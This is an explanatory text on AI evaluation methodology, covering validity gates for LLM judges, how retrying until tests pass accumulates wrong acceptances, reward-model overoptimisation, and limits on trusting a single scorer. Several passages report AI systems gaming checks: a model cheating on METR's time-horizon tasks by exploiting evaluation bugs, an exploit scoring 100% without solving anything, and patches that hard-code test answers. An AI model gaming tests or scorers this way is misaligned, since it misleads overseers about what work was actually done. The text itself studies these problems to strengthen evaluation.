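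## Stopping an evaluation because its scorer has failed

A stopping rule ends data collection because the results are precise enough or because more data isn't worth collecting. A *validity gate* ends an evaluation because the scorer has failed a requirement that the evaluator wrote down in advance, for example that an LLM judge must repeat its verdict on at least 91 of 100 saved answers. If the judge repeats only 80 verdicts, the evaluator stops and reports no score for the system under test. The judge's failure isn't evidence that the system is good or bad. If the purpose was to rule out a dangerous capability, the developer still doesn't know whether the model has it.

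A failed validity gate is therefore different from a negative result. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) asked whether two language models translate a verbal theory into more similar programs when the theory is written as explicit instructions instead of prose. The plan listed 13 validity gates and 27 criteria for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis. No analysis met more than 6 of the 27 criteria. This counts against the hypothesis because Panossian accepted the data as valid; if the data had been invalid, the same result would not have been evidence either way.

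A failed gate doesn't always identify the fault. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, stops a block of the experiment if there is a failure in a control run without the planned disturbance, but notes that such a failure alone doesn't prove a defect in the harness.

### Two campaigns that ended at their gates

The fullest account of such a stop is *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, by Haoyuan Zhu of the University of Sheffield and Jie Zhang of Ranplan Wireless. They wanted to know whether a language model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the observer, read 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the steps and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

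Zhu and Zhang first had to show that the observer was repeatable. They measured a tenth of the cases twice in the same session and ranked each problem's four solutions by probability both times. The gate required a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings. The median was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable groups were below 0.90.

In a second campaign, the observer ranked ten solutions directly. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests unchanged, byte for byte. The gate required the same complete ranking for 99% of them, but the observer gave it for only 78%.

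Every software check passed. In the first campaign's main run, all 3,312 calls got a response without a retry. In the second campaign's replay, all 100 requests matched their stored fingerprints, and the recorded details, such as the model name, were the same on both days. Both campaigns still stopped at their gates, after a total of 52,988 attempted requests, and the original research question remains untested.

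### Three causes

The first cause was a bias towards particular labels. In an early version, the observer answered A for "correct" and B for "wrong", or the other way round. When Zhu and Zhang swapped the labels, the rankings tended to reverse (median correlation −0.63). They then asked every question both ways and averaged the log-odds of "correct". If these are 1.2 when A means correct and 0.4 when B does, the average is 0.8 and the bias is half the difference, 0.4. The observer was still biased in the run that scored 0.400, but averaging had removed most of the bias from the results, so that failure had another cause.

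The second cause was that the solutions were too similar to rank. A repeat typically changed the observer's probability by 0.0067, well within the separate limit of 0.03. But the smallest gap between two solutions to the same problem was typically 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20 million times smaller than the change from a repeat. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties.

The choice of problems made this almost inevitable. GPT-4o mini got 78% of its solutions right, and only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions, so the rest had no difference in correctness to detect. The median correlation was 0.77 when the observer had seen half of the steps, but zero for a quarter or all of them.

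The third cause was that the observer gave different answers to identical requests. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. That can reverse the order of two nearly equal solutions. In half of the 22 rankings that changed, the only difference was that two adjacent solutions had swapped places. This explanation fits the results, but Zhu and Zhang couldn't confirm it without access to the provider's systems.

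### Why more sampling did not help

Asking the observer more often and averaging its answers reduces noise, but it can't create a difference between solutions that the observer rates the same. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each probability with the average of many yes-or-no answers. The median correlation was 0.33 with 8 answers per measurement and 0.57 with 500. Even with 500 answers per measurement, which would take 748,000 calls, none of 500 simulated attempts passed the gate.

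Averaging rankings might help with the second gate. In another simulation, two combined rankings were identical 98% of the time when each was built from five single rankings, and 99.9% of the time when each was built from nine. But this simulation treats the changes as random swaps of neighbours. If a few nearly tied pairs cause most of the changes, averaging will help less.

### What the follow-up experiments found

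Zhu and Zhang then replayed the same 100 requests under different conditions, with plans registered beforehand. The table gives the share of requests that got the same complete ranking on two occasions.

| Conditions | Same complete ranking |
|---|---|
| Same provider, same day | 80.5% |
| Same provider, different days | 80.0% |
| Four providers, same day | 74% to 88% |
| Own server, no other traffic | 98.7% |
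| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

Waiting overnight had made no difference, so the original 78% was ordinary noise and not drift. A second round over five more days gave nearly the same result. Changing providers didn't solve the problem. Some providers return a "fingerprint" to identify their server configuration, but one provider's rankings matched only 88% of the time even though its fingerprint never changed.

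The researchers ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to make results independent of batch size. Other traffic still raised the disagreement rate from 1.3% to 10.7%, excluding malformed replies. If malformed replies count as disagreements, the rate was 7.2% without other traffic and 17.0% with it.

A scorer that fails a gate for ranking similar solutions can still detect many wrong ones. In a further test, the observer ranked one correct solution against nine that contained planted errors. When the error was at least 0.1% of the correct value, the observer put the correct solution above the wrong one in 79% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. The type of error mattered more than its size.

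Zhu and Zhang report that they fixed the second campaign's calibration plan only after seeing two development results, so they don't call that campaign fully pre-registered. They had fixed the replay procedure and its 99% threshold before the replay began. They couldn't check the follow-up requests byte for byte against the originals, because the archive hadn't stored the originals exactly as sent.

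### How to set the threshold

Zhu and Zhang chose both thresholds without measuring how well the observer could do. A scorer needs a true agreement rate of about 99.5% to have a 90% chance of passing a gate of 99 matches out of 100, and none of the four providers came close to that rate. The gates were bound to fail, and Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown this.

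The recommended procedure has three steps. The evaluator first runs a pilot to measure the scorer's noise and the differences it has to detect, then simulates how often a healthy scorer and a degraded one would pass. Finally, the evaluator fixes the threshold, but only if the healthy scorer passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%.

Suppose an LLM judge repeats 95% of its pass/fail verdicts in a pilot. The evaluator decides that a judge repeating only 85% would be too noisy for the planned comparison. If the verdicts are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing each possible gate.

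| Answers rescored | Matches required | Healthy judge (95%) passes | Degraded judge (85%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 4% | almost never |
| 20 | 19 | 74% | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 40% |
| 100 | 91 | 97% | 6% |

With 20 answers, no threshold separates the two judges well enough, so the evaluator needs a larger test. With 100 answers, a threshold of 91 matches separates them well enough, but a threshold of 99 would reject the healthy judge 96% of the time.

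The pilot's 95% is an estimate. If it came from 100 answers, the true rate could be as low as 89%, and a judge with that rate would pass the last gate only a third of the time. A larger pilot reduces this risk.

The evaluator has to derive the degraded rate from the purpose of the evaluation. Otherwise it is tempting to set a threshold that the available scorer happens to meet. If the pilot shows that the judge isn't repeatable enough for that purpose, the evaluator should find a better judge or ask a less ambitious question rather than lower the threshold.

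A repeatable judge can still be wrong, so the plan also needs a gate on errors, such as a minimum share of planted errors that the judge must catch, with a threshold set in the same way. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

### One set of replays, three results

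The 100 replays in the second campaign also show why the evaluator has to choose the metric before seeing the data. The complete ranking matched in 78 replays, and the top-ranked solution matched in 95. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, so the replays contain 4,500 pairs, of which 4,436 (98.6%) were in the same order.

| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The complete ranking | 78% |
| The top-ranked solution | 95% |
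| The order of each pair | 98.6% |

All three figures are correct. They differ because swapping two neighbouring items makes the complete rankings disagree but changes only one of 45 pairs. An evaluator who chose the metric and its threshold after seeing the results could call the observer unusable or almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had already committed to the complete ranking and reported a failure.

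Their metric was stricter than some uses require. If an evaluator only needs the best of ten solutions, agreement on the top-ranked one is the relevant figure. The metric should match the claim the evaluator wants to make, and the plan should give the reason for choosing it.

### When someone finds a defect during the run

A gate covers only the problems the evaluator anticipated. Suppose two systems are halfway through 500 tasks when an engineer notices that the harness loses every answer containing a comma. The evaluator has to decide what to repair and which results to discard.

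| What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The scorer misread outputs that the harness had saved intact | Repair it and rescore all saved outputs of every system |
| The harness changed what a system saw or could do | Void all runs that could be affected, repair the harness and rerun them for every system |
| The provider never delivered the task to the system | Replace the run, within a limit set in advance |
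| The system used up its allowed steps | Count a failure |

*EnvOS* uses the last two rules. Its plan allows at most two replacements in each cell of the design and six in each block. It also determines whether a run is valid before checking whether the agent succeeded.

The rule for voiding runs must not depend on their verdicts. If the evaluator reruns only the failed tasks, a system gets a second chance at those but keeps its lucky passes. It is safer to void every run made with the defective version of the code or during the period when the defect was present. During one follow-up, two of Zhu and Zhang's programs accidentally wrote to the same folder, and 21 requests ended up with conflicting readings. They voided the whole day's data, repeated the day later, and kept the voided data for disclosure. This took more work than repeating the 21 requests, but it prevented them from choosing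 which readings to keep.

Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide whether to stop the evaluation. That person needs a description of the defect and a list of the affected runs, with the systems' names hidden to conceal which system would benefit. In a small team where everyone has seen the results, a rule written before the run can replace this person. Without such a rule, the report should at least state what the team knew when it decided. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) does this in its list of deviations, which has a column for the results the researchers had seen when they made each change.

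Debugging only until the result looks right is a form of optional stopping. Suppose systems A and B are tied, and each of ten repairs moves the gap between them by one point, in either direction with equal probability. An evaluator who makes all ten repairs before looking will find A ahead 38% of the time. An evaluator who looks after each repair and stops as soon as A leads will find A ahead 75% of the time. Even if every repair was justified, the result is biased because the evaluator left the remaining defects in place once A was ahead.

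To avoid this, the evaluator can list the checks in advance, apply them to every system and to passes as well as failures, and complete the list whatever the scores are. Most debugging should happen on tasks that won't count toward the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger validation runs before the full evaluation. It also advises comparing early results with published scores to detect a badly served model. This is sensible, but evaluators who investigate only surprising scores will miss defects that produce expected scores.

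Some scorer defects are found only after the results are in. A review of *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) found that its scorer had missed some deletions and some uses of a planted password. The paper kept the registered counts as its main result and reported the corrections separately. *Scientific Agents* (2026) instead made the corrected results primary and reported the original ones for comparison. Corrected verdicts should be more accurate, but keeping the registered ones protects against selective repairs. Either choice is acceptable if readers can see both sets. If they support different conclusions, the evaluator should test the claim again on new data.

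Even careful checking can miss defects in a scorer. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent ran the studies under a researcher's direction, and a model from another company reviewed each report against the raw records. The agent noticed by chance that a program returned exactly the output that its hidden tests had supposedly rejected, which neither the gates nor the reviewers had caught. According to the paper, similar defects may remain.

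### PREP-Eval and similar protocols

General protocols for AI evaluation partly cover this. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator registers the plan in a time-stamped repository, privately if the details are sensitive, and later explains any deviations in the final report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly asks evaluators to commit in advance to what they will report, and to record deviations with a time and a reason.

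In PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to set success criteria, which may include a limit on how much results vary between repeated trials. But they don't require evaluators to stop without a conclusion if the scorer exceeds that limit. Pilots are optional and come after registration, so a team that follows the phases in order could repeat Zhu and Zhang's mistake of registering a threshold before knowing whether any scorer can reach it. Because evaluators may return to earlier phases, a team can avoid this by running the pilot first and then registering the threshold before it collects any data that count.

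Their protocol also allows deviations if the evaluator explains them. An explanation is enough for a changed chart or an additional analysis, but it can't replace a check on the scorer. The plan for *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, required two people to re-validate the revised coding scheme before the main data extraction continued. The researchers revised the scheme but continued the extraction without this check. They disclosed the omission, but readers still don't know whether the revised scheme would have passed.

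### Whether pre-registration is too rigid

Evaluators may have only days to test a new model, and its behaviour may make their plan obsolete. A fixed plan could then force them to complete a useless test or discard a useful one. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early prevents expensive surprises and that a registered plan still allows exploration, since it only shows which decisions came first. But they concede that their full protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine tests.

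A gate for a scorer takes much less work than the full protocol, and evaluators can do most of that work before the new model arrives. The International Network describes pre-registration as agreeing on the experiments, and even drafting the report, before getting the model ready for testing. Evaluators can reuse the pilot data and the threshold for the next model if they recheck the scorer on a sample of that model's output. The check can be cheap. Zhu and Zhang's 100 replays cost about 0.30 yuan, or roughly four US cents.

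A gate can also stop only part of a study. *When the harness decides success* (2026) describes one hypothesis that could be tested only if the model reasoned at the steps where clues appeared. The plan required this reasoning in at least 10 of 20 calls. The model reasoned at those steps in none, and then in 6 on a harder version of the task, so the researchers dropped that hypothesis and continued with the others.

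The objection is strongest when a gate fails for a reason unrelated to the quality of the data. One of Panossian's gates allowed only a single attempt at each run. Three runs timed out during a check of stored files, before the program had read any of their data, and Panossian repeated them. The software then marked the whole stage as invalid. Panossian disclosed this and treated the data as valid, which seems reasonable, and the hypothesis failed anyway. If it had succeeded, readers would have had to trust someone who could gain from waiving the gate. A better rule would have allowed repeats of runs that failed before the program read their data, and a trial run of the software might have shown the need for such a rule.

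## Retrying until the scorer says pass

Many coding agents write a patch, run the tests, and try again until every test passes. Research loops that search for a better program or prompt often work the same way. As with optional stopping in significance tests, the results determine when the search ends, and each further attempt gives the scorer another chance to accept wrong work.

### How wrong acceptances accumulate

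Suppose an agent works on 1,000 tasks. For 500 of them, each attempt has a 0.5 probability of being correct, and the agent cannot solve the other 500. The scorer accepts all correct work (a = 1) and 2% of wrong work (b = 0.02).

With one attempt per task, the agent solves 250 of the 500 solvable tasks, and all 250 solutions pass. Five of the 250 wrong attempts at solvable tasks also pass, as do 10 of the 500 attempts at impossible tasks. Of the 265 passes, 250 (94%) are correct.

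Suppose the agent can now try each task up to 50 times and stops at the first pass. Each attempt at a solvable task passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51, so practically all 500 solvable tasks eventually pass. Of those passes, 0.50/0.51 are correct, which gives 490 correct results and 10 wrong ones. The scorer rejects all 50 attempts at an impossible task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of impossible tasks add 318 wrong results, so 490 of the 818 passes, or 60%, are correct.

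| Attempts allowed | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share correct | Chance that a pass on the last allowed attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 15 | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 433 | 38 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 476 | 58 | 89% | 60% |
| 10 | 490 | 101 | 83% | 5% |
| 50 | 490 | 328 | 60% | under 1% |
| unlimited | 490 | 510 | 49% | – |

After five attempts, only 14 solvable tasks have not yet passed, compared with 452 impossible ones. Attempts 6 to 50 therefore add about 14 correct passes and 270 false ones.

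This wouldn't happen if all tasks were equally hard. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct. Every attempt then gives a correct pass with probability pa and a wrong pass with probability (1 − p)b, however many failures came before it. Retrying therefore doesn't change the share of passes that are correct.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If all 1,000 tasks had p = 0.25, the average in the example, 94% of passes would be correct with either one attempt or 50, but retrying would raise the number of correct results from 250 to 943.

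Real tasks vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Newer systems also have tasks they can't solve. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified have failed the same 26 of its 500 tasks, though some of those tasks may have tests that reject every correct solution.

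The example also assumes that b is the same for every task. Suppose instead that the tests for 2% of the tasks accept anything and all the other tests are perfect. The average b is still 0.02, but retrying adds no wrong acceptances on the impossible tasks, because the 10 with useless tests pass at the first attempt and the rest never pass. With 50 attempts, 97% of passes would be correct. Real scorers probably fall between these two cases, so the average b isn't enough to predict how much harm retrying will do.

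Wrong acceptances accumulate because the agent keeps trying after failures, not because it stops at the first pass. An agent that made all 50 attempts and then submitted one of the passes at random would be right just as often. In Iyengar's tests on programming problems, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation.

### What experiments have found

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) seem to have been the first to state this limit, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each of the short Python tasks in HumanEval. They used the original tests as the scorer and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ to determine which passing solutions were correct.

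They showed that retrying can't always make up for a weak model. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing answers, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. They also gave each correct result a value of 1 and each accepted wrong result a penalty. When the penalty was four times that value, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free computation. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

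Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the limit is so low. A new task has a 58% chance of being easy, meaning that Llama solves it in 87% of attempts. That chance falls to 17% after the scorer rejects one attempt and to 3% after it rejects two. As the number of attempts grew, the share of passes that were wrong rose much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

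Stroebl and colleagues report more "false positives" from weaker models, while Iyengar finds that the false positive rate on the same benchmark rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication, but the two papers use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues count wrong results as a share of passes, while Iyengar's rate is b, the share of wrong results that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with b at 0.015, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with b at 0.31. Then 12% of the weak model's passes are wrong but only 3% of the strong model's, although the strong model's b is 20 times as high.

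These experiments used old models. Rao, Yu and colleagues (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026) tested a newer one, Qwen3-8B, on maths problems, using a scorer that compares the final answer with a key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 passing answers from each group, without knowing which group each answer came from.

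| Attempts needed | Passing answers that the mathematicians judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

The increase from the first group to the last is much larger than chance would explain. The rate in each group is harder to interpret, because Rao and colleagues were also concerned with lucky guesses, so "wrong" probably includes correct answers with unsound reasoning. When two language models repeated the check on larger samples, the trend was the same, but they flagged far fewer answers, at most 24% in the last group.

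*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks by frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus. An AI agent compared each patch with the task description and wrote tests for requirements the patch seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour being tested. One patch, for example, let a program assign new values to an array in reverse order but failed when those values came from the same array.

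The new tests refuted 1,545 of the passes (34.4%), which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Some of the refutations may be mistaken, because AI agents made the final decisions about what the descriptions require. If the refutations are right and the 4,375 failed runs were scored correctly, b is 1,545/5,920, or 26%. Yao and colleagues examined individual runs, so they didn't measure how wrong passes accumulate over retries. With b at 26% in the example, 56% of passes would be correct after one attempt and 44% with up to five.

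### When a system learns from the verdicts

So far b has been fixed, and wrong acceptances have accumulated by chance. If developers train a system on the scorer's verdicts, or use them to choose between versions, b rises. For example, the leap-year tests use only 2023, 2024, 1900 and −4. Code with an honest mistake may or may not fail them, but a patch that just stores the expected results for those inputs always passes.

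Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any output that passed. On solvable tasks, this reinforces correct and wrong passes equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. On impossible tasks, every pass is a wrong acceptance, so training reinforces only wrong acceptances. If b on these tasks starts at 2%, it reaches 40% after five rounds and 95% after ten. An agent that reads the test output between attempts falls between random retrying and training. It doesn't change permanently, but it can aim later attempts at the tests, so they are no longer random draws.

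The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a scorer that learns from examples of people's preferences. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

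R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output has moved from where it started, and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), so a developer who goes 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost the whole gain. Larger language models overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones, and penalising the distance moved brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance.

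*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Developers still lack a general rule for how far they can safely optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly took the reward model as given and didn't examine how much optimisation its training data could support.

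Rao and colleagues found a similar effect with an answer checker. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of passing and failing answers, drawing either 2 or 16 answers per problem. Drawing 16 produced three times as many training pairs, but the resulting model averaged 20.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 21.7% for the model trained with 2. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses among the additional passing answers, but the drop is small, and the larger sample could also have caused it in other ways.

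Zhang and colleagues report that an exploit scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models METR had tested with its standard agent harness.

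| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. All three estimates also count undetected cheating as success. METR relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond the state of the art.

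### What the remedies cost

The next table shows the effect of several remedies on the 1,000 tasks. The second scorer accepts 95% of correct work and, unless stated otherwise, 10% of the wrong work that passes the first scorer.

| Procedure | Correct results | Wrong results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 attempts | 490 | 328 | 60% |
| Up to 5 attempts | 476 | 58 | 89% |
| Up to 50, then the second scorer once | 466 | 33 | 93% |
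| Up to 5, then the second scorer once | 453 | 6 | 99% |
| Up to 50, then a second scorer that accepts 70% of the remaining wrong work | 466 | 229 | 67% |
| Up to 50, retrying until both scorers pass | 499 | 49 | 91% |

Capping the number of attempts is the simplest remedy, and it loses only the solutions that later attempts would have found. If a wrong result does C times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile as long as a pass on it has a probability above C/(1 + C) of being correct. In the example, C = 1 requires 50%, so the agent should stop after five attempts. C = 4 requires 80%, which allows three attempts. C = 20 requires 95%, which even the first attempt doesn't meet.

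A low cap often sacrifices little accuracy. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of answers from which a scorer picked the highest-rated one. With ten answers, accuracy was typically within about 3 points of the best reached with any number. But if a developer chooses the cap from a measured curve of accuracy against number of answers, chance influences the choice. Guaranteeing the whole curve to within about 3 points, for up to 64 answers to each of 100 questions, took 192,000 answers with a standard method and 79,133 with theirs.

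A second scorer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change reduced that rate by a quarter. More tests from the same source may not help either. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model chose among 64 programs using tests it had written under a false premise. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong choices unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by 2.6 points on another.

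The second scorer also costs money and rejects some correct work. Yao and colleagues' full audit requires a long agent session for every passing run. Their cheaper version audits a random sample and reuses the resulting tests on other runs of the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of what the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

Reporting the number of attempts takes almost no effort and shows where to look for wrong results, though it doesn't remove any. In the example with up to 50 attempts, 284 of the 818 passes come after the fifth attempt. A person who reviewed only those would find 270 of the 328 wrong results. The count has to include attempts made by restarting the agent, and the report should also include the number of tasks that never passed.

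Abstaining means returning no result when the evidence is too weak. With a cap of five, the agent returns nothing for 466 tasks, and only 14 of those are solvable. Abstaining loses far more solvable tasks if the scorer often rejects correct work and the agent has no second attempt. Iyengar describes a coding agent that solved 32.5% of its tasks with one attempt each. When an LLM judge withheld the patches it considered doubtful, the figure fell to 25.1%. That comparison doesn't account for the wrong patches the judge stopped, so abstaining could still be worthwhile where errors do serious harm.

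### When a held-back scorer wears out

A held-back scorer is a second scorer whose verdicts never go back to the system or influence its development. In the last row of the table, the agent retries after the second scorer's rejections too, so the two scorers act as one with b = 0.002. The result looks good at 50 attempts, but with up to 500 attempts the share of passes that are correct falls to 61%. If the agent also learns from the rejections, b rises, the decline comes sooner, and no independent check is left to reveal it.

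Developers can make scores less reliable by repeatedly using the same scorer to choose between versions of an agent, even if the agent has no access to the scorer. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions on 100 held-back tasks, each version solves about half, and they keep the one with the highest score. Chance alone will make that score about 9 points too high on average. Scores can also become less reliable if the tests become public and enter training data, and the scorer may miss new kinds of error that a stronger model makes.

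Zhang and colleagues separated these uses when they developed Veritas, their system for writing scorers. They tried 32 rounds of changes and kept four that improved its results on a set of validation tasks, while holding back other tasks for testing. Veritas's κ with the official verdicts was higher than the best competitor's by 0.06 and 0.03 on the two benchmarks used during development, and by 0.08 and 0.07 on two benchmarks added after the design was final. The repeated selection therefore doesn't seem to have inflated its lead, though the benchmarks differ too much for a precise comparison.

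Developers can reserve one scorer for the final version and record every use of it. Once they change the system because of its verdict, they need new tasks or a new scorer for the next final test. They can still use the old scorer to find faults during development, but its verdicts no longer give an unbiased estimate of how often the system is right.

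## What must hold for a scorer to be the only check

Developers who trust their final scorer may want to release everything it passes without anyone reading the work. The argument for doing so has six premises, in which "the producer" means the person or system that did the work.

1. The scorer enforces everything the user needs.
2. Someone has measured its rate of wrong acceptance on the kind of work the producer now submits.
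3. That rate holds up when developers select or train systems with the scorer.
4. The scorer's errors are independent of the producer's, and the producer can't alter the scorer or its evidence.
5. A wrong acceptance costs a limited amount, and someone can find it and undo it.
6. Someone keeps checking the scorer.

If all six premises hold, a reviewer would find few errors among the passes, and those errors would do little damage. The premises can partly make up for each other. For example, a developer who can undo any mistake within minutes doesn't need a precise estimate of b, the share of wrong work that the scorer accepts.

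### Whether the scorer covers what the user needs

Even a formal proof may not cover what the user needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Engineers in other fields allow for such gaps with a safety margin, such as designing a bridge for twice the expected load. Software has no clear equivalent of this margin, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but believed no such problems existed yet.

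A developer can narrow what the user relies on the code to do. Someone who needs a leap-year function only for 1900 to 2100 can check all 201 years against the calendar rule, leaving no year untested. The same user may also want the patch to be readable and to leave the rest of the program working, and tests for the function cover neither. An evaluator can list these needs and plant an error that violates each one to see whether the scorer catches it, but this can't reveal needs that nobody thought to list. The assumption that a scorer covers everything the user relies on is therefore safest for narrow tasks.

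### What testing can show about very rare errors

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no prior opinion about it. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it needs a billion failure-free hours. Civil aircraft were allowed at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The limit excluded software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable.

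In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. If a system fails on one in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. For one program, they extrapolated that the last fault that had to be removed would have taken 340,000 years to appear.

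These figures are for systems that handle ten inputs a second. If a system handles only one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Scorers are often closer to this case, because a producer may need an hour to do work that the scorer checks in seconds. However, Butler and Finelli note that testers also have to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. By the 3/n rule, showing that b is below one in a million requires the scorer to reject all of three million submissions that someone knows to be wrong.

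Safety engineers generally accept this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Design for Validation* quotes a British aviation official who admitted that his authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft.

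Few scorers need to be that reliable. Showing that b is below 0.5% takes 600 planted errors, which is feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The 1993 papers are therefore a strong objection to the claim that a scorer practically never accepts wrong work, but not to weaker claims.

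Even a modest reliability claim depends on the choice of test cases. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a prediction holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and that nobody knows how to transfer a reliability estimate from one environment to another. Past success gives only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and the assessor had no prior opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a scorer that met its target on the output of ten earlier models, the expected chance of meeting it on the next model's output is 11/12, or about 92%.

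### Conservative Bayesian inference

All of these calculations assume that the assessor knows nothing except the test results. In practice, someone may have proved part of the scorer correct or read every line of a short program. A Bayesian can include this knowledge in a prior, but a complete prior requires more opinions than anyone can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two, and assumes the least favourable prior that is consistent with them.

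Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the scorer never accepts wrong work. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability is all on a single error rate q. After n wrong submissions without a wrong acceptance, the probability that the scorer accepts the next one is

0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

A large q would probably have shown up in the tests and a tiny q does little harm, so the worst value lies in between, close to 1/n. It gives a result of about 0.04/n. An assessor who considered all error rates equally likely would get about 1/n, so the prior knowledge lowers the result by a factor of 25. Reaching one in a billion then takes 40 million clean tests instead of a billion.

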